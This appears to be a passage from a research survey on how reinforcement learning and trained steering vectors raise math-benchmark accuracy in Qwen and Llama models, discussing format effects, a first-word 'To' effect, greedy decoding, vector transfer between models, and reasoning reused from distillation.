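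The starting scores were low partly because the reward required the answer to appear in a box, so a model that solved a problem but left out the box got nothing. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.8% here, but 27.8% on MATH-500 with the prompt in Venhoff and colleagues' October version. Full reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.8% to 27.4%, about the same as the untrained model's score with the other prompt. Training did more than fix the format on GSM8K, where full training reached 76.5% and the vectors 70.4%, compared with 37.8% for the untrained model with the other prompt.

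#### What the vectors do

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) studied how such vectors work. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, vectors at every layer raised average accuracy on six math benchmarks from 14.3% to 42.9%, almost matching the 43.8% from training all the weights. A single vector at one of the middle layers reached about 40%.

A vector at the last layer alone raised accuracy to 29.4%. It can only change the logits, and its main effect was to make "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the last-layer vector's gain and over a third of the gain from full training. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the favored word was "Step", and the effect was weaker.

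The effect of starting a response with "To" depends on the model. When Lin and colleagues forced the distilled Qwen-7B to begin with "To", its traces became much shorter and less accurate. A distilled model that begins this way gives a quick answer instead of a long trace, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B seems to give a worked solution.

The decoding method explains another part of the gain. The untrained model scores 14.3% with sampling and 24.8% with greedy decoding. Adding "To" helped by a similar amount with greedy decoding, which would bring the score to about 35%. Together, the extra word and greedy decoding would recover roughly 70% of the gap to the fully trained model, although greedy decoding might raise that model's score too.

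Other vectors work differently. The one at the second-to-last layer acts mostly through the final feed-forward network, and it also favors words that continue the work, such as "calculations" over "solution". The middle-layer vectors produce the largest gains, but Sinii and colleagues couldn't trace their effects to a single component. They didn't find that the vectors induce backtracking, so the gains don't show that the base model could already backtrack.

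The researchers also applied vectors from one model to related models. On a scale where 1 is the gain from a model's own vectors, vectors from base Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.74 in the Instruct version, and those from the Instruct version scored 0.28 in the base model. Transfer across the Qwen models ranged from −0.34 to 0.94. Related models therefore often share useful directions, as Ward and colleagues found for backtracking, but further training can make a transferred vector harmful.

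### Reinforcement learning on a model that can already reason

Reinforcement learning can also bring back behavior from earlier reasoning training. Qwen 3 models can answer with or without a long reasoning trace, depending on a setting in the prompt. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) finds that when researchers train such a model with the trace turned off, its answers grow longer and more reflective, and its activations move toward those it has with the trace turned on. Scaling up the weight changes from this training brings accuracy close to the level reached with the trace on, but not above it.

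The researchers then swapped the values in a small part of the activation space between Qwen3-8B before and after this training. The trained model lost most of its gain when given the original values, and the original model acquired a considerable part of that gain when given the trained ones. Because the values come from the models' own activations, the test doesn't depend on an arbitrarily chosen steering strength, as most steering experiments do. The result is good evidence that this training reused an existing ability. But Qwen3-8B had already learned to reason by distillation, so the result doesn't show whether its base model had that ability too.
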